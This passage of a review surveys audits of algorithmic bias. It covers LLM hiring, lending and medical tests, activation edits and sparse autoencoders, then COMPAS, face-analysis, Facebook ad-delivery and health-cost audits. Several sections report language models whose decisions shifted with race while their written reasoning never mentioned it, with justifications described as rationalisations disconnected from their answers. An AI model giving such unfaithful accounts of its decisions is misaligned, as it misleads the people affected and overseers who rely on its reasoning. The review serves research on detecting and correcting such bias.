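Grok 4.1 Fast was unusually open. It mentioned one race-related concept in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, and in one case noted that an applicant called Shanice probably belonged to an underrepresented minority. In the admissions task, it sometimes gave minority status as a reason to accept an applicant. This openness made its biases in that task easier to see, and none were unverbalized, but Arcuschin and colleagues point out that the underlying biases were still there. In the loan task, Grok often noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. The procedure counts that as disclosure, so it would miss a case where the background affected the decision anyway.

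To check their method, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour certain concepts, and sometimes to hide that it was doing so. The procedure found 85% of the secret biases and correctly excluded all the openly stated ones. But it can find only concepts that the suggesting model proposes, and it can't detect when a model cites a proxy instead of the concept itself.

The procedure needs only the tested model's answers and written reasoning, not its internal states, so someone with ordinary paid access could run it. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that working out exactly how a concept affects a decision would take more than this kind of access.

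Veldanda asked whether models also explain identical decisions differently to different groups. He gave five models a decision that had already been made, such as a rejected job application, and asked them to justify it to two people who differed only in a demographic detail, often signalled by a name. The explanations differed in length by an average of 30 words, and Veldanda reports significant disparities on all eight of his measures. But he tested whether the absolute difference between two explanations was greater than zero, and two texts that aren't identical will usually differ in length, so the result doesn't show that one group consistently gets worse explanations.

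### Hiring tests with realistic details

Earlier researchers had found that telling language models not to discriminate nearly eliminated racial and gender gaps in their assessments of job candidates. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, suspected that those tests were too simple. They took 111 real CVs from information technology workers and changed the names to suggest a black or white, male or female candidate. They then asked models whether to interview each person, and included one of four instructions against discrimination in every test.

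With little other information, four open models, whose parameters anyone can download, showed racial gaps in interview rates of no more than about two percentage points. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. In some tests, they also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. These additions produced gaps of up to 12 points, despite the instructions against discrimination. Adding details about Meta raised the gap for Mistral Small 24B from 2 points to 11.

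The gaps consistently favoured black candidates over white ones and women over men. They remained about as large when Karvonen and Marks left out the phrases praising diversity that came from Meta's careers page, which suggests that those phrases did not cause them. Favouring a historically disadvantaged group still means treating candidates differently by race or sex, and an employer that relied on such a preference could face a claim of disparate treatment.

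In some tests, GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini had to reason before answering. This removed the racial gap that Meta's description had caused, but the gap returned when the researchers added the 10% limit. They searched the written reasoning for references to race or gender, by keyword and with GPT-4o, and found none. They also found no mention of either in Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning on 63 CVs where its decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender.

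Arcuschin and colleagues found smaller gaps of 3 to 5 percentage points when they used the same CVs and always asked for reasoning. They think the reasoning reduced the gaps. If so, asking a model to reason may make it somewhat fairer without showing readers the bias that remains.

### Editing a model's internal directions

Since instructions had failed, Karvonen and Marks changed what happened inside the model. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each of its layers it computes a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. Researchers have found that a concept often corresponds to a direction in these numbers, meaning a particular pattern of increases and decreases. The edit to remove the influence of race has four steps:

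1. Run the model on invented scenarios about white people and about black people, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by how much that number usually varies, so that a few highly variable numbers don't dominate, and scale the whole list to a length of one. This gives the race direction.
3. Measure how far along this direction each group's average lies, and take the midpoint.
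4. When the model reads a new CV, move its activations to the midpoint along the race direction, and leave everything else unchanged.

In symbols, if v is the list of activations, u the direction and b the midpoint, the edited list is

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u is the position of v along the direction. Suppose the white scenarios average 2 and the black scenarios 6, so the midpoint is 4. If one CV produces a value of 5.5 and another 2.5, the edit moves both to 4, and they no longer differ along that direction in the rest of the calculation. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and gender together, at every token and layer.

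The edit usually reduced the gaps to under one percentage point, and always to under 2.5. It also worked when the CVs had no names and the only clue to race was membership of an alumni group. Before the edit, the models favoured candidates linked to Georgetown or Emory less than candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically black. The race direction came from scenarios unrelated to these colleges. The edit therefore seems to have acted on something more general than a reaction to particular names, and it reduced the bias from a proxy that deleting names would have left in place.

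It lowered Gemma 3 12B's score on a standard test of general knowledge from 73.2% to 69.5%, though the other three models lost only about one percentage point or less. The experiment covered just two races and two genders, and its tests generally lacked the detailed job descriptions that real employers use.

Karvonen and Marks corrected the bias without establishing why the models favoured black and female candidates. The correction required access to the models' activations, so they could edit only the open models. An employer that rents a closed model from its developer can run the CV test and find the gap, but cannot correct it this way.

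### Equal decisions with race still encoded

A model's outputs can also look fair while its activations differ by race. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested Gemma 3 12B on 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. The applications in each pair were identical except that one had a name associated with white Americans and the other a name associated with black Americans. The model approved 27.3% of the applications with white names and 27.1% of those with black names. Its decisions differed in only 22 pairs, 12 in favour of the white name and 10 in favour of the black one, which is about the split that chance would produce.

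Tripathy and Buckmann then compared the activations at the last token, just before the answer. The average difference between the black and white versions grew from almost nothing in the first layer to a length of about 1,200 in the next-to-last layer, then fell to about 8 in the final layer. The activations themselves are also large, and at the two layers where the researchers compared the difference with the activations' size, it was only about 1% as large.

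To find out whether this difference could affect decisions, the researchers multiplied it by up to 40 and added it to the activations. In the middle layers, pushing 32 approved applications with white names towards the pattern for black names turned nearly all the approvals into refusals. Pushing applications with black names towards the pattern for white names had much less effect. In another model, Qwen2.5 14B, applications with black names were more sensitive. In Llama 3.1 8B, the pushes mostly made the answers incoherent.

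These pushes were much stronger than the effect of any applicant's name in ordinary use. A difference that starts at 1% of the size of the activations reaches about 40% when multiplied by 40. Tripathy and Buckmann ran a control with differences between names of the same race, and it reversed far fewer decisions. But those differences were much shorter, so multiplying them by the same number gave a weaker push. A control with pushes of equal length would be more convincing.

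The experiment shows that the model carries information about race, and that amplifying this information can change the model's decisions. The researchers also found that hostile instructions or a small amount of extra training could make the model discriminate.

### Whether an unused association is a bias

Some researchers would call such a model biased even if its decisions were always equal. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, define bias as a mechanism by which irrelevant attributes, such as race or gender, affect a model's internal assessment of what someone can do. They compared models' activations on sentences from self-described experts and novices, and used the difference as a scale of expertise. When they shifted activations toward the expert end of this scale, the models generally wrote more complex answers and recommended hiring more candidates.

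A user's position on the scale rose when she mentioned a relevant occupation, as it should, but it also shifted with race, gender and income when nothing else changed. However, the complexity of the answers hardly varied with race or gender, and hiring rates in a separate test did not differ significantly between groups. The internal shifts did not follow a single prejudice. Gemma 2 2B placed white and black users above Hispanic and Asian users, while Gemma 2 9B placed black, Hispanic and low-income users high on the scale.

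If bias is a difference in how a system treats people, an association that never affects a decision is not a bias. The same is true if bias is defined by the reasons for a decision, because a forbidden reason must still play some part in it. Finding information inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) compared the activations of Mistral 7B with survey data on the opinions of American demographic groups. A simple calculation on 128 numbers from inside the model came 21–31% closer to the survey results than the model's own answers did. But the model's information about the groups barely affected its answers, since replacing the whole identity described in the prompt moved its predictions by less than 2% of their error.

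A model may also need to represent race to understand what people write. It could hardly recognise that a job advertisement excludes black applicants without a concept of race. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) warns that training a model to suppress sensitive concepts can make it worse at detecting bias.

It is hard, though, to show that an association never affects decisions. The mortgage applications in Tripathy and Buckmann's experiment contained a name and five short facts, much like the simple tests in which Karvonen and Marks found little bias. Both experiments tested Gemma 3 12B, which treated black and white mortgage applicants equally but favoured black job candidates once the prompt included realistic details about a company. An association that has no effect in one setting may affect decisions in another, so finding an association is a good reason to run more tests on outputs.

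Other software may use a model's activations without having it produce an answer. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) raises this concern about models that process both images and text. When a worker's gender was unclear, several such models encoded florists and nurses as female but answered "male" if forced to choose. A program that sorted pictures by the internal encoding would reproduce a different stereotype from the one in the answers.

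### Searching with sparse autoencoders

The methods described so far start from an attribute that somebody already suspects, but a sparse autoencoder can suggest associations that nobody had in mind. This second neural network represents a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. People, or another language model, label a feature by reading the passages where it is most active. This method describes what the model has computed from the input, whereas feature attribution scores the words in the input.

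Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, applied the technique to two Gemma 2 models reading hospital discharge notes. They looked for the features that best predicted whether a patient was black or white, although only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. In both models, the strongest feature was active on phrases such as "African American". In the smaller model, it was also active on pregnancy complications that are more common among black women, and on cocaine use, imprisonment and gunshot wounds. Someone testing only the outputs would have had to think of each association before testing for it.

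Ahsan and Wallace then increased this feature while the models judged whether patients might become belligerent. The share of patients judged to be at risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Increasing a feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one. None of the written explanations mentioned race as a factor. Ahsan and Wallace chose the size of the increase partly because it produced many "yes" answers, so these figures show that the association can affect a judgement but don't measure how much it normally does.

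They also tried to repair the bias by switching the feature off. In a simple task, the models invented patients with a given condition, and the researchers counted how many were black:

| Condition | Unchanged model | Instruction to avoid stereotypes | Feature switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

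In all three cases, switching off the feature reduced the share more than the instruction did. Ahsan and Wallace treat a lower share as better, but fibroids and gestational hypertension are more common among black women, so the lowest share is not necessarily the right one.

The repair barely worked on more realistic tasks. The models had to judge from a patient's notes whether she was at risk of a condition, or from a medical scenario whether someone should receive pain relief. The researchers changed only the patient's stated race. Switching off every feature related to race changed the models' preference for "yes" over "no" by at most 2.9%, and slightly reduced the racial gap in two of five tests. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the gap in four of the five, though it overcorrected in the test on cocaine. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in complex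 cases information about race is mixed with medical information, so removing one would damage the other.

Karvonen and Marks found the opposite. In their tests, instructions failed and an internal edit worked. They edited a whole direction at every layer, while Ahsan and Wallace switched off a few features, mostly at a single layer. The tasks and models also differed, so neither experiment shows that internal repairs are generally better or worse than instructions.

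Sparse autoencoders can also miss what they are supposed to find. Tripathy and Buckmann used them on Gemma 3 12B and found no feature that was recognisably about race, even though a direct comparison of activations had revealed a difference. Feature labels can also mislead. A public database described one Gemma 2 feature as about vehicle maintenance and repairs, but in hospital notes it was active on heart-valve replacements. An auditor who searched such labels for "race" and found nothing would have weak evidence that the model ignores race.

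### Names, invented applicants and newer models

Most of these experiments use names to signal race, but a model that reacts to a name may not be reacting to race alone. Veldanda notes that a name can also suggest social class and cultural background, and that some names are more common than others in the text that models learn from.

Language models can often infer a candidate's demographic group from a CV even when the name is removed. *Beyond the Name* (2026) tested this on CVs without identifying details, and the models inferred the right group about 76% of the time. When the clues were faintest, the rate ranged from 9% to 69% depending on the model. Comparing two CVs that differ only in name therefore tests one clue among many. A model that rates both equally may still treat real candidates unequally, because their CVs differ in other ways too.

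The size of a gap also depends on how many applicants are borderline, because changing one sentence or name will rarely alter the decision on someone who is clearly qualified or clearly unqualified. A set of invented applications will show larger gaps than a real lender might see if it includes many borderline cases, and smaller gaps if it includes few.

Developers have since replaced many of the models in these experiments, but newer models have similar problems. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic with a guessing game. One urn holds mostly red chips and another mostly blue, and the model must work out which urn a chip came from. It sees one chip, receives another participant's report about a second, and must state how likely the report is to be true. An answer of 0.5 means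 that the model gives the report no weight. The researchers varied only the description of the participant.

With its reasoning set to high effort, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna set aside 46% of reports from participants described as black and 9% from those described as white. Among the reports it assessed, average trust was slightly higher for black participants (0.85) than for white participants (0.81). An audit that left out unassessed reports, as audits commonly do, would find this small advantage for black participants and miss the much larger disadvantage. GPT-5.6 Terra set aside more reports from white participants than from black participants, while Claude Opus 5 never set aside any.

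The written justifications didn't explain these choices. Luna wrote that it had no independent information about one participant's honesty and chose 0.5. Opus gave much the same reason about another participant but chose 0.9. Arnold and colleagues conclude that the justifications are rationalisations with no connection to the numbers.

Written reasoning sometimes reveals more than the output. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) studied models that write code for users with different stated identities. References to nationality were 21.6 percentage points less common in the final responses than in the reasoning before them. Such evidence may not always be available. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how more capable AI could weaken auditing and monitoring.

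Arnold and colleagues also tested remedies that don't require access to a model's activations. Telling a model to ignore the participant's description made it set aside between 63% and 93% of reports from every group, including participants with no description. Feedback worked better. The researchers had the models play 12 rounds with the same participant, scored their estimates, and showed them after each round whether the report had been true. By the last rounds, the difference in trust between black and white participants with identical records had fallen below 0.02 in four of the five model settings. Feedback is rarely this quick in real decisions, and an employer may wait months to learn whether a new employee is any good.

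## Audits done without the developer's help

The experiments on language models mostly used invented applicants. To find out how a deployed system treats real people, outsiders need records of its decisions or a way to test the live product, and they often have to get these without the developer's help. In *Opening AI's black box*, Scheffler (2026) quotes computer scientist Danaé Metaxa, who describes an AI audit as a way to understand a system by probing it and measuring its outputs, without direct access to its internals.

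### ProPublica's audit of COMPAS

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, the risk score that a judge had cited in sentencing Eric Loomis, was biased against black defendants. Its journalists never saw the formula. They got the scores from a customer, the sheriff's office of Broward County, Florida, which used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the steps:

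1. Under Florida's open-records laws, the journalists obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 assessed before trial.
2. They downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. In a random check of 400 cases, they found errors in 3.75%.
3. They counted someone as a reoffender after a new arrest within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and other minor violations. Two years was also the period that the developer's own guide used.
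4. They treated any score from 5 to 10 as a prediction of reoffending, and compared predictions with outcomes for 7,214 people. The sheriff's records gave each person's race.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate: non-reoffenders whom COMPAS flagged | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: reoffenders whom COMPAS rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
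| Positive predictive value: flagged people who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) opens with two people arrested for petty theft. COMPAS gave a risk score of 8 to an 18-year-old black woman who, with a friend, had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter. It gave a 3 to a 41-year-old white man who had shoplifted tools and had already served five years in prison for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. Two years later, she had no new charges and he was in prison for stealing from a warehouse. Error rates for thousands of people can establish a pattern that these two cases can't.

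The developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), replied that COMPAS was unbiased because its scores were equally predictive for both races. Black and white defendants with high scores were about equally likely to reoffend. ProPublica agreed that about 60% of flagged defendants in both groups had reoffended, but answered that the errors still affected the two groups very differently. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, 2016) supported Northpointe's position, concluding that the journalists had used faulty statistics and failed to show racial bias.

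### How both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the figures each side relied on are connected:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the positive predictive value. The base rate, p, is the share of a group that reoffends. If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV and FNR, the formula gives them different false positive rates.

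Suppose a tool scores 1,000 people in each of two groups, and 50% of the first group and 30% of the second reoffend. In both groups, the tool misses 40% of reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone the tool flags | 500 | 300 |
| Non-reoffenders the tool flags | 200 | 120 |
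| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

A flag is right 60% of the time in both groups. But people in the first group who would not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in the second. If base rates differ between groups, a developer can't equalise a tool's predictive value and both error rates unless the tool makes no mistakes.

The developer can choose which of these measures to equalise, but doing so has drawbacks. Chouldechova calculates that if COMPAS gave black and white defendants the same false positive rate while keeping the predictive value equal, it would miss about 70% of black reoffenders. The developer could instead let the predictive values differ, for example by setting a separate cut-off for each race. Chouldechova thinks this may sometimes be the best choice, though explicit racial cut-offs could count as disparate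 treatment.

Which measure matters most depends partly on how a court uses the score. Suppose every flagged defendant gets an extra 12 months in prison. At ProPublica's error rates, among defendants who would not have reoffended, black defendants would serve on average about 2.6 months longer than white defendants. If flagged defendants instead get help, such as drug treatment, the extra flags might be a benefit. A judge who wants to know how seriously to take a high score needs the predictive value. Publishing the formula would not settle which measure to use, because the disagreement is about how to distribute mistakes.

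Analyses that required no access to COMPAS also show that unequal criminal records do not fully account for the gap in false positives. The gap persisted among defendants with few or no earlier offences. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high score were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. The ratio fell to 1.7 when Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge.

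The journalists also helped the debate by publishing their data. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a serious mistake in the data. The journalists had correctly left out people with less than two years of records who had not reoffended, but they had kept 998 people from the same period who had reoffended. Removing these people lowers the base rates of reoffending to 43% for black defendants and 30% for white defendants, and the predictive values to 55% and 49%.

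The false positive rates don't change, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds, while Northpointe's claim of equal predictive value becomes slightly weaker. Northpointe had used the same data in its reply without noticing the mistake.

### What the secret formula kept from outsiders

ProPublica could measure the disparity, but tracing its cause was much harder. Its analysis suggested that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score after adjusting for age, sex, earlier crimes and later reoffending. Rudin, Wang and Coker dispute this result in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018). They tried to reconstruct part of the scoring formula from ProPublica's data and some extra probation records.

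Rudin and colleagues started with age. Northpointe's guide for practitioners contained an equation in which each extra year of age lowers the score by the same amount. The researchers looked at the lowest scores at each age, which often belonged to people with no criminal history before the current arrest. These people's scores should differ mainly because of age, so if the equation were right, the scores would lie on a straight line, but they lay on a curve. The researchers estimated that an extra year lowered the raw score for general reoffending by 0.056 up to age 33, but by only 0.021 after 50.

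This affects the argument about race because the black defendants were younger, with a median age of 27, compared with 33 for white defendants. Misjudging the effect of age can therefore make part of it look like an effect of race. Rudin and colleagues subtracted their estimate of the age effect and trained models to predict what was left of the score. Adding race to the inputs reduced the best model's typical error only from 0.520 to 0.506. They conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history, and that ProPublica went wrong by assuming a linear effect of age.

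That criticism doesn't quite fit ProPublica's published analysis, which sorted defendants into three age bands. But the bands were broad enough to put a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old together, so some of the effect of age could still have looked like an effect of race.

The reconstruction is uncertain too. Rudin and colleagues had none of the 22 questionnaire answers on work, education and drug use, some of which may be proxies for race, and their models predicted the rest of the score poorly. Anyone with the formula could have seen how it used age and which answers affected the score, but they would still have needed data on race to determine whether an answer acted as a proxy for it.

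Northpointe replied that its guide gave only an informal description. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin, Wang and Coker point out that the description was an equation. Northpointe also said that every agency using its scores has full access to the scoring process. The researchers answer that the person being scored does not. COMPAS was therefore more open to its customers than to defendants and researchers.

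#### A transparent rule with the same kind of gap

Rudin and colleagues also tested a rule that anyone could memorise, which predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and for nobody else. Its false positive rate was about ten percentage points higher for black defendants than for white defendants, and its false negative rate was about ten points lower. These gaps are about half as large as COMPAS's, but the rule still fails ProPublica's test.

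Rudin and colleagues see this as the advantage of openness. When people know that a rule counts youth against a defendant, they can argue about whether that is fair, but with COMPAS they are left arguing about what the formula contains.

In "The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction", Cynthia Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker argue mainly that secrecy is unfair in itself, whatever the error rates. They describe Glenn Rodríguez, who was denied parole and only then noticed an error on his COMPAS form. He couldn't show that the error had changed his score, because he didn't know how the score was calculated. They also found a man with 40 earlier charges, including armed robbery, who had the lowest possible score for violence. They suspect that someone had entered his record wrongly or left part of it out, but they had no way to check. Errors like these need not affect one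 group more than another, so the objection to secrecy would apply even if COMPAS were unbiased.

#### Whether secrecy buys accuracy

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that a simple model with two inputs did nearly as well as COMPAS, whose formula is secret. The inputs were the defendant's age and number of earlier convictions (Dartmouth, *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers*, 2018). Untrained people recruited online were also about as accurate as COMPAS. Its secrecy might be easier to defend if it predicted better than public formulas.

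COMPAS's developer, equivant, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the tool uses six inputs to assess risk, not the 137 that Dressel and Farid had reported, and that most of the 137 measure a person's needs. It also suspected that they had built and tested their two-input model on the same data, which would exaggerate the model's accuracy.

A later experiment supports the finding about simple models more strongly than the one about people. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) built a simple statistical model from five facts about each defendant. It was right 68% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS and 64% for online participants who learned after each guess whether they had been right. But algorithms beat people on three other sets of cases. On one, which covered violent crime, COMPAS and the simple model were both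 right 89% of the time, compared with 60% for participants who got no feedback.

These results strengthen Rudin's case for interpretable models in criminal justice, but they don't show that such models would be fairer. Rudin and colleagues report that a very simple model based on age and earlier offences is just as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. Replacing COMPAS with such a model would let defendants check their scores but would leave the racial gap in errors about the same.

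### Face analysis before and after an audit

COMPAS could be audited only because a public office held the scores. Outsiders who can buy access to a product can build their own test instead. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. Two existing test sets contained mostly lighter-skinned faces (about 80% and 86%), so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. They labelled each face by sex and by skin type on a six-point scale from dermatology, counting the three darkest types as darker skin.

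The programs were between about 88% and 94% accurate overall, but it was hard to tell from these figures how unevenly the mistakes were distributed. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, after the companies had learned of the results, and reported the changes in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Program | Error rate, lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Error rate, darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate, darker-skinned women, 2018 |
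|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |

Raji and Buolamwini also tested programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. For darker-skinned women, Amazon's error rate was 31.4% and Kairos's was 22.5%. This suggests that public criticism had pushed the three companies in the first audit to improve, although nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos on these photographs in 2017. Those three companies also knew what the test looked like, so their improvement on it may overstate their improvement on other photographs.

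Outsiders could find this bias, but they couldn't establish its cause. The obvious possible cause was a shortage of darker-skinned women in the training data, and Microsoft said it had expanded its training data as part of the fix. Only the companies could retrain the programs, and they did so without disclosing how they worked. Outsiders could still confirm that error rates had fallen.

These figures are now out of date. IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition in 2020, and in 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw its tool for inferring sex from faces. Much of the later testing has examined a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. In December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*, which covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers. The developers submitted their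 software voluntarily, and NIST measured its errors without needing to know how it worked.

Many of the algorithms were 10 to 100 times more likely to confuse two different people from some groups than from others. False matches were especially common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia. But some algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, which again suggests that training data is a cause. The most accurate algorithms tended to have smaller differences between groups. NIST has continued to test new algorithms for demographic differences, so buyers no longer have to rely on a single audit from 2018.

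### Who gets to see an advert

Online advertising is harder to audit because each person sees only the adverts shown to them. An advertiser chooses an audience, such as adults in North Carolina, but the budget rarely covers everyone in it. The platform decides who in that audience sees the advert, partly by predicting who will respond. An employer could therefore target men and women equally but reach mostly men, without knowing why.

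In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues tested how Facebook delivers adverts by buying some themselves. They ran adverts for different jobs at the same time, with the same budget and target audience. In the most extreme cases, the adverts reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white for lumber industry jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% black for taxi company jobs.

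Facebook reported the sex and location of the people who saw an advert, but not their race. The researchers inferred it using North Carolina's voter records, which often include race. They gave Facebook a list of black voters from some parts of the state and white voters from others, so that a viewer's location revealed their race. They then repeated the test with the areas swapped, in case the areas themselves affected the results.

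Users might have caused the skew by clicking on some adverts more than others. To test this, Ali and colleagues took pictures likely to appeal to men or to women and made them almost completely transparent. People saw a blank space, but software could still read the picture. Facebook still showed the "male" pictures to more men and the "female" pictures to more women. Viewers could not have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so the platform must have been classifying the images and predicting who would be interested.

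#### Separating qualifications from the platform's choices

The lumber and cashier adverts were for different jobs, so Facebook could have argued that different people were qualified for them. Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann dealt with this objection in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021). They paired adverts for jobs with similar requirements at companies whose workforces differed. For example, Domino's and Instacart both need delivery drivers, but Domino's drivers are mostly men and a larger share of Instacart's are women.

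If a platform considered only qualifications, both adverts in a pair should reach about the same share of women. On Facebook, the Instacart advert reached a larger share of women than the advert paired with it. Delivery of the paired adverts for software engineers and sales staff also reflected the existing gender difference between the companies' workforces. Imana and colleagues found no such skew on LinkedIn, so it seems avoidable in job advertising.

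*Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) used the same approach for race. It paired adverts for for-profit colleges that had historically enrolled many black students with adverts for comparable public universities. Facebook showed the for-profit colleges' adverts to a relatively larger share of black users.

Paired adverts can rule out some explanations, but they don't reveal how the platform made its predictions. The public results would look the same whether it used a person's sex directly, relied on a proxy such as the pages they had visited, or learned the pattern from earlier responses to the same company's adverts.

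Outsiders can still test a fix that they could not have made themselves. Meta, Facebook's owner, later introduced a system to reduce demographic differences in who sees housing adverts, under a settlement with the Justice Department. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), Imana and colleagues tested the system by buying adverts. It reduced the differences but raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. Readers would not have learned this from a report that gave only the difference between groups.

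### What an outside auditor needs

An auditor needs data on outcomes to measure mistakes, and the COMPAS audit used public arrest records. But an arrest is not the same as an offence. According to FBI figures cited by Chouldechova, police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many people recorded as non-reoffenders may have reoffended.

This matters for bias if police catch offenders from one group more often. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people in each of two groups reoffend, and police arrest 60% of the reoffenders in one group and 30% in the other. The records would show reoffending rates of 24% and 12%, although the true rate is 40% in both groups. A tool that predicted these arrests perfectly would flag twice as many people in the more heavily policed group, yet look unbiased on every measure that relies on the records. Reading the formula wouldn't expose the problem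 either, because the problem is in the arrest data.

For other systems, such as hiring programs, nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have done, so an auditor can compare selection rates but can't tell which rejections were mistakes.

Auditors also need to know which group each person belongs to. The sheriff had recorded defendants' race, Buolamwini and Gebru labelled faces by hand, and Ali and colleagues used voter records. Without this information, a disparity can go unnoticed even when every decision is public. US rules generally stop lenders from asking about race on applications for credit other than mortgages, so an outsider often has to guess it from names and addresses, as Blattner and colleagues did. The guesses will be wrong for some people, and names and addresses don't reveal characteristics such as disability.

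Choosing which groups to compare is also difficult. *Gender Shades* found its largest gaps by grouping people by both sex and skin type. An auditor who compared only men with women, or only lighter with darker skin, would have found smaller gaps.

Finally, an auditor needs a lawful and practical way to obtain the system's decisions. Anyone with a credit card could buy adverts or send photographs to the face programs, but the companies could change the price, the terms or the information they returned. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University who were studying political advertising with data that volunteers had agreed to share. Facebook said their method broke its rules and threatened users' privacy.

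Outsiders have no ready way to test many AI systems. A bank's lending model or an employer's screening program runs on private applications, and submitting invented ones may require false statements that break the terms of use or even the law. The company also holds the records that would show whether an applicant's rejection is part of a pattern.

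## Audits done with access to records or models

Some auditors obtain records that companies and public bodies usually keep private. A hospital or vendor may share them with researchers, a city may release them under public records law, and a regulator can demand them. Four such audits examined a tool for choosing patients, a vendor's hiring tests, a city's screening of welfare applications, and a credit card. The auditors had different kinds of access, so comparing the audits gives some idea of which kind of access matters for finding bias.

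### A health program that predicted costs

Many US health systems offer extra help, such as a team of dedicated nurses, to patients with complex needs. The help is expensive, so they use commercial software to predict who will need the most care. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Their developers usually keep them proprietary, so outside researchers can rarely examine them.

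Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had better access for *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* because they worked with a large academic hospital that used one of these tools. They had the risk scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, along with their insurance claims, diagnoses and test results. They also knew which data went into the tool and what its developer had built it to predict. If a patient's score was in the top 3%, the hospital automatically put them forward for the program. It referred others in the upper half to their doctors, who considered whether the program would help them.

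Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. They calculated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The disadvantage to Black patients appears only after accounting for how ill they were. They made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those selected, so the hospital was selecting them at a higher rate than white patients, and comparing selection rates would not have revealed this disadvantage.

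The bias arose because the tool predicted medical costs instead of illness. Because Black patients have less access to care, health systems spend less on them than on equally ill white patients. In an example from Chicago Booth, a Black patient and a white patient each generate $5,000 in costs, but the Black patient is, on average, sicker.

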